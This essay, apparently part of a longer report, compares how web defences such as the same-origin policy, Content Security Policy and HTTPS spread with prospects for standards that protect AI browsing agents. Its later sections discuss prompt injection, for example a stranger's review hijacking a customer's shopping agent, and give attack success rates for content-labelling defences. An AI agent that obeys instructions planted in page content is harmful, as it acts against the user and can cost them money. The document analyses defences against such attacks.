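A bank that wants to refuse payments from unsafe agents needs a definition of a safe agent, and standards bodies write such definitions. With browsers, usually one vendor shipped a defence, others copied it, and a standards body wrote it down years later.

### Fifteen years to define an origin

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers, publishes the internet's technical standards as numbered documents called RFCs. *The Web Origin Concept* (RFC 6454; Barth, 2011) defined an origin in December 2011, about fifteen years after Netscape shipped the same-origin policy. By then every major browser enforced some version of the policy, which the RFC described as having "evolved largely organically".

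RFC 6454 could not repair the policy's odd boundaries, because websites already depended on them. Barth gives the example of a university that puts all students' pages under one host name, in separate folders such as example.edu/~student. Browsers treat these pages as a single origin, so a script on one student's page can read another's. Cookies are older than the modern idea of an origin and follow different boundaries, which has caused security flaws. Browsers disagreed about which files on the user's own disk counted as one origin, and the standard let each browser keep its existing behavior.

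The document was still useful because it gave designers of new features one precise definition to rely on. Robots.txt, a file listing pages that a site's owner wants automated programs to avoid, took even longer to standardize. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and the IETF published a standard for it in 2022.

If agents follow the same order, the boundaries in the first popular products will probably end up in the standard, whether or not they are good.

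### From a Mozilla paper to a W3C standard

Content Security Policy, which lets a site list the scripts it allows, began at Mozilla. *Reining in the Web with Content Security Policy* (Stamm, Sterne and Markham, 2010) argued that websites would never filter out every malicious script, so browsers should refuse to run the ones that got through.

A site sends its policy in a header, a line that accompanies the page but that visitors don't see. This one, for an auction site, adapts one of their examples to today's format:

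```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; img-src *; script-src scripts.example.com
```

- `default-src 'self'` restricts everything without a rule of its own, such as fonts and frames, to the site's own origin.
- `img-src *` allows images from anywhere, so sellers can link to their own photographs.
- `script-src scripts.example.com` allows scripts only from that one server.

Suppose an attacker gets a script into the description of an item. If the code is in the description itself, the browser doesn't run it, because a policy like this blocks all inline scripts unless the site makes an exception. If the description points to a script on the attacker's server, the browser doesn't fetch it, because that server isn't on the list.

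The site's own inline scripts stop working too, so its developers have to move them into separate files. To see how much work this took, Stamm and colleagues converted a copy of Mozilla's add-ons website. In a quick scan, they found 125 inline scripts, 182 pieces of code attached to buttons and other elements, and 58 uses of a function that turns text into code. The changes took about four hours, and the researchers expected other sites to adopt policies easily and gradually. They had never worked on that website before, but they had invented the system, so their time was a poor guide to how long others would need.

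Google soon added the feature to Chrome under a different header name. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes standards for web pages, had a candidate standard by November 2012. Its *Content Security Policy Level 2* (2016) became a full standard four years later. *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026) was still a working draft in August 2026, although Chrome had supported most of it since 2016.

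### Policies that don't protect

In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues used Google's search index to find out whether these policies worked. Roughly 1.7 million of about a billion host names had a policy. Many were identical copies, including one that Alibaba used for more than 600,000 small shops on its platform. The researchers automatically checked the 26,011 different policies for known ways around them.

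| Policies | Number | Share that an attacker could bypass |
|---|---|---|
| All different policies | 26,011 | 94.72% |
| In force and meant to restrict scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% |
| Of those, without an obvious hole | 2,437 | 51.05% |

The most common weakness was "unsafe-inline", an exception that lets inline scripts run. It appeared without a safeguard in 87.63% of the policies meant to restrict scripts. The exception removes the protection because the browser can't distinguish an attacker's inline script from the site's own.

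The 2,437 stricter policies had no such exception, but their lists of approved servers were often unsafe. Some servers return a script that includes text from the request, so an attacker can put code into a request and get it back from an approved address. Across all the policies, the median list had 12 entries, and one unsafe entry was enough to defeat the policy. Of the 15 entries that policies listed most often, 14 had this weakness or a similar one. The owners of those servers had little reason to fix these weaknesses, since they did no harm until somebody else's policy relied on the servers.

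An attacker would still need a cross-site scripting flaw to break into one of these sites, but the policy wouldn't help if they found one. Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended replacing the lists with a nonce, a random value that the server creates for each page and attaches to every script it means to run. An attacker can't guess the value, so an injected script won't have it.

Ten years later, more sites have a policy, but many of the policies are still weak. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* describes a crawl in June 2026 in which 170,057 of 819,002 sites had one, up from about 1,400 sites in 2016. A nonce appeared in 24.7% of the policies and "unsafe-inline" in 46.8%. Report URI sells a service for monitoring such policies, but HTTP Archive's *Web Almanac* (2025) gives an even worse figure: 92% of the policies that restrict scripts contain "unsafe-inline". The figures probably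 differ because many policies don't restrict scripts at all and only, for example, stop other sites from framing the page. Both figures somewhat overstate the problem, since browsers ignore "unsafe-inline" in some policies that also use a nonce.

In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to track 10,000 popular domains and described a "long-term struggle" for site operators. Even allowlists that looked secure could include a misspelled or expired domain that an attacker could register.

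Developers keep "unsafe-inline" mainly because it is hard to remove, not because they are careless. They have to know every inline script on every page, including those that outside companies added. Visitors don't notice that a defence is missing, but they do notice when a mistake in removing "unsafe-inline" breaks the site.

### How HTTPS spread

HTTPS encrypts the connection between browser and site, so nobody in between can read or alter the page. Browsers supported it before 1996, but according to Report URI, only 62,043 of the top million sites had adopted it in 2015. By June 2026 the number was 658,038, or 80.3% of the sites that answered.

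Expense and effort had been among the obstacles to adopting HTTPS. A site operator had to obtain a certificate, which could cost hundreds of dollars a year, install it, keep renewing it and make sure that the page loaded nothing over an unencrypted connection. Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, argued that the root problem was that HTTPS was "an option, not a default".

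Then several organisations began to push websites to use HTTPS. In August 2014 Google started to favour HTTPS sites in its search results, though *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (Google, 2014) described this as a lightweight signal that affected fewer than 1% of searches. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, began giving away certificates in 2015 and had more than 20 million in use by January 2017. Early that year, Firefox and Chrome started to warn users who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. In 2018 Chrome began labelling all unencrypted pages "Not secure". *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that the number of top sites using HTTPS by default doubled between early 2016 and early 2017.

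These measures overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Mirian and colleagues studied a million sites and found that smaller ones were more likely to have HTTPS if their hosting company set it up automatically and for free. A site's age made little difference. This is only a correlation, but it fits the timing. Free certificates made HTTPS cheap, and the warnings gave owners a reason to adopt it.

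Google increased its pressure on websites to adopt HTTPS only as HTTPS became common. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask for the user's permission before the first visit to any public site without HTTPS. In 2014 the same prompt would have interrupted people on most websites, and many would have changed browsers.

### What moves site owners

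The same-origin policy reached everyone because browser makers could enforce it without asking websites to do much. HTTPS and Content Security Policy both needed work from site owners, but while major browsers warn visitors when a site lacks HTTPS, none warns them when it lacks a Content Security Policy. This suggests that a defence requiring substantial work from millions of sites spreads widely only if a dominant company rewards sites for adopting it or penalises those that don't.

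Two cases can't establish a general rule. X-Frame-Options, a one-line header against framing, spread without any penalty. But the *Web Almanac* reports even that header on only about 30% of all sites, compared with 67% of the thousand most popular.

A large provider can also turn on a feature for its customers. Report URI found 289,021 sites with browser error reporting enabled, up from around 12,000 in 2020. About 97% of them had the reports sent to an address belonging to Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and had turned the feature on itself.

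Penalties can backfire when a browser has no way to check what a site claims. In 2001 Internet Explorer 6 began to block some cookies from sites that didn't publish a machine-readable summary of their privacy policy, in a format called P3P that the W3C was about to standardise. Many sites published one, but the browser couldn't verify its claims the way it can verify a certificate. In 2010 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University examined the summaries on 33,139 sites and found errors in 11,176 of them. Many operators had copied a text that got their cookies accepted, regardless of what it said.

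### Standards for agents

Agent standards are appearing much faster than RFC 6454 did, but still after deployment. OpenAI and Google adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) in spring 2025, a few months after its release. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects.

| Organisation | Work on agents | What it asks for | Who must comply |
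|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, the US standards institute | AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026 | Sets no rules itself; supports industry standards and research on agents' security and identity | No private company |
| Linux Foundation | MCP | A common format for messages between agents and tools | Anyone whose tool should work with MCP products |
| W3C community groups | WebMCP, a draft | A way for a page to offer functions to an agent, such as a flight search | Nobody; the groups' drafts are not W3C standards |
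| IETF working groups | Web Bot Auth and AI Preferences | Ways for a bot to prove who runs it, and for a site to state how AI may use its content | Nobody, though a site can turn away bots that don't identify themselves |
| OWASP, a nonprofit for software security | Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025 | Nothing; it lists risks, starting with the hijacking of an agent's goal, and countermeasures | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |

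None of these standards requires anyone to build an agent that resists prompt injection or keeps websites apart. MCP comes closest to being compulsory, because a tool that ignores it won't work with many agents, but a tool only needs the right message format to be compatible. The first version had no rules for checking who was calling a tool, and later versions made such checks optional. The MCP specification recommends that users be able to refuse a tool call but acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce this.

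Voluntary documents can gain force when a powerful organisation adopts them. Federal agencies must follow NIST's catalogue of security controls, and NIST has been adapting that catalogue to AI agents, so companies that sell to the government may eventually have to comply. OWASP's older guidance for websites mattered more after the payment card industry cited it in its security rules for businesses that accept cards. According to Report URI, those rules now also require shops to authorise the scripts on their pages and detect changes to them, which is much of the work that site owners had neglected.

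Europe's Cyber Resilience Act may go further. It classes browsers as important products. From December 2027, a browser maker will need an outside assessor unless it follows an approved European standard, in which case it can assess its own product. If the standard for browsers covers built-in agents, browser makers will have a strong reason to follow it. But it would apply only to them, not to website owners.

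### Who would label the web?

SPIDES needs site operators to label untrusted content, and ceLLMate needs someone to list what each request to a site does. Meng and colleagues expect operators to write these lists to protect their users. They point out that operators already maintain Content Security Policies, robots.txt files and OAuth scopes (the permissions an outside program can request from an online service).

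Two of these precedents are weak. A service must define permissions for outside programs if it wants them to connect, and a robots.txt file takes minutes to write and mostly benefits the site. Content Security Policy is the closest match because it mainly protects visitors and needs continuing work. Its record is poor, which Iqbal cites as a reason not to rely on websites at all.

A single mistake can also defeat labels, as it did so many policies. Iqbal notes that in tests of the content-masking system, one mislabelled element raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%. A much simpler defence, which only adds instructions to the model's prompt, had a rate of 8%.

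An operator currently loses little by leaving labels out. If a stranger's review on a shop's page hijacks a customer's agent, the customer or the bank usually bears the loss.

Google could change that, as it did with HTTPS. Chrome's agent could ask for confirmation more often on unlabelled sites, so that shops without labels lost sales. This would hurt Google more than the HTTPS warnings did, since customers might prefer a rival agent that interrupted them less. It could also fail as P3P did, because a browser can't easily check whether text that a shop labels as its own really is. An operator in a hurry could mark the whole page as trusted to avoid the extra confirmations.

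The companies behind website software are a better hope. WordPress runs about four in ten websites and stores readers' comments separately from the owner's articles, so its developers could label comments by default in a single update. Website builders already add other protections by default. The *Web Almanac* found a Content Security Policy on about 96% of sites made with GoDaddy's website builder. But default labels wouldn't cover most advertisements or sites with custom software.

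Outsiders could also write some of the rules. Meng and colleagues suggest an employer's IT department or trusted volunteers, like those who maintain EasyList, a list that many ad blockers use. Volunteers would probably cover popular sites well and small ones hardly at all.

### Sites that want agents to stay away

Some operators would rather have no agents on their sites. Amazon sued Perplexity over its shopping assistant, and a news site funded by advertising may earn nothing when an agent reads an article for a user. The *Web Almanac* reports that the share of sites with bot protection rose from 26.5% to 31.1% in a year, although these services also block spam and other problems that predate agents. Such operators have no reason to pay for labels that would make agents safer and therefore more popular.

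Websites might publish rules that restrict agents, however. With ceLLMate, a shop could let agents compare prices but not buy anything. Whoever runs the agent would still decide whether to enforce those rules, and a vendor whose customers want to buy things has a reason to ignore them. Web Bot Auth creates a similar conflict. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests in 2025, before the IETF had finished the standard, but a signature also makes an agent easier to block. Vendors will probably keep signing only if enough sites let signed agents in.

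Labels are therefore most likely to appear first in online shops, because the site and the agent's vendor both profit from a completed purchase and the card networks can set conditions. Forums and comment sections have much less to gain from labels, even though strangers can most easily leave instructions for an agent there.
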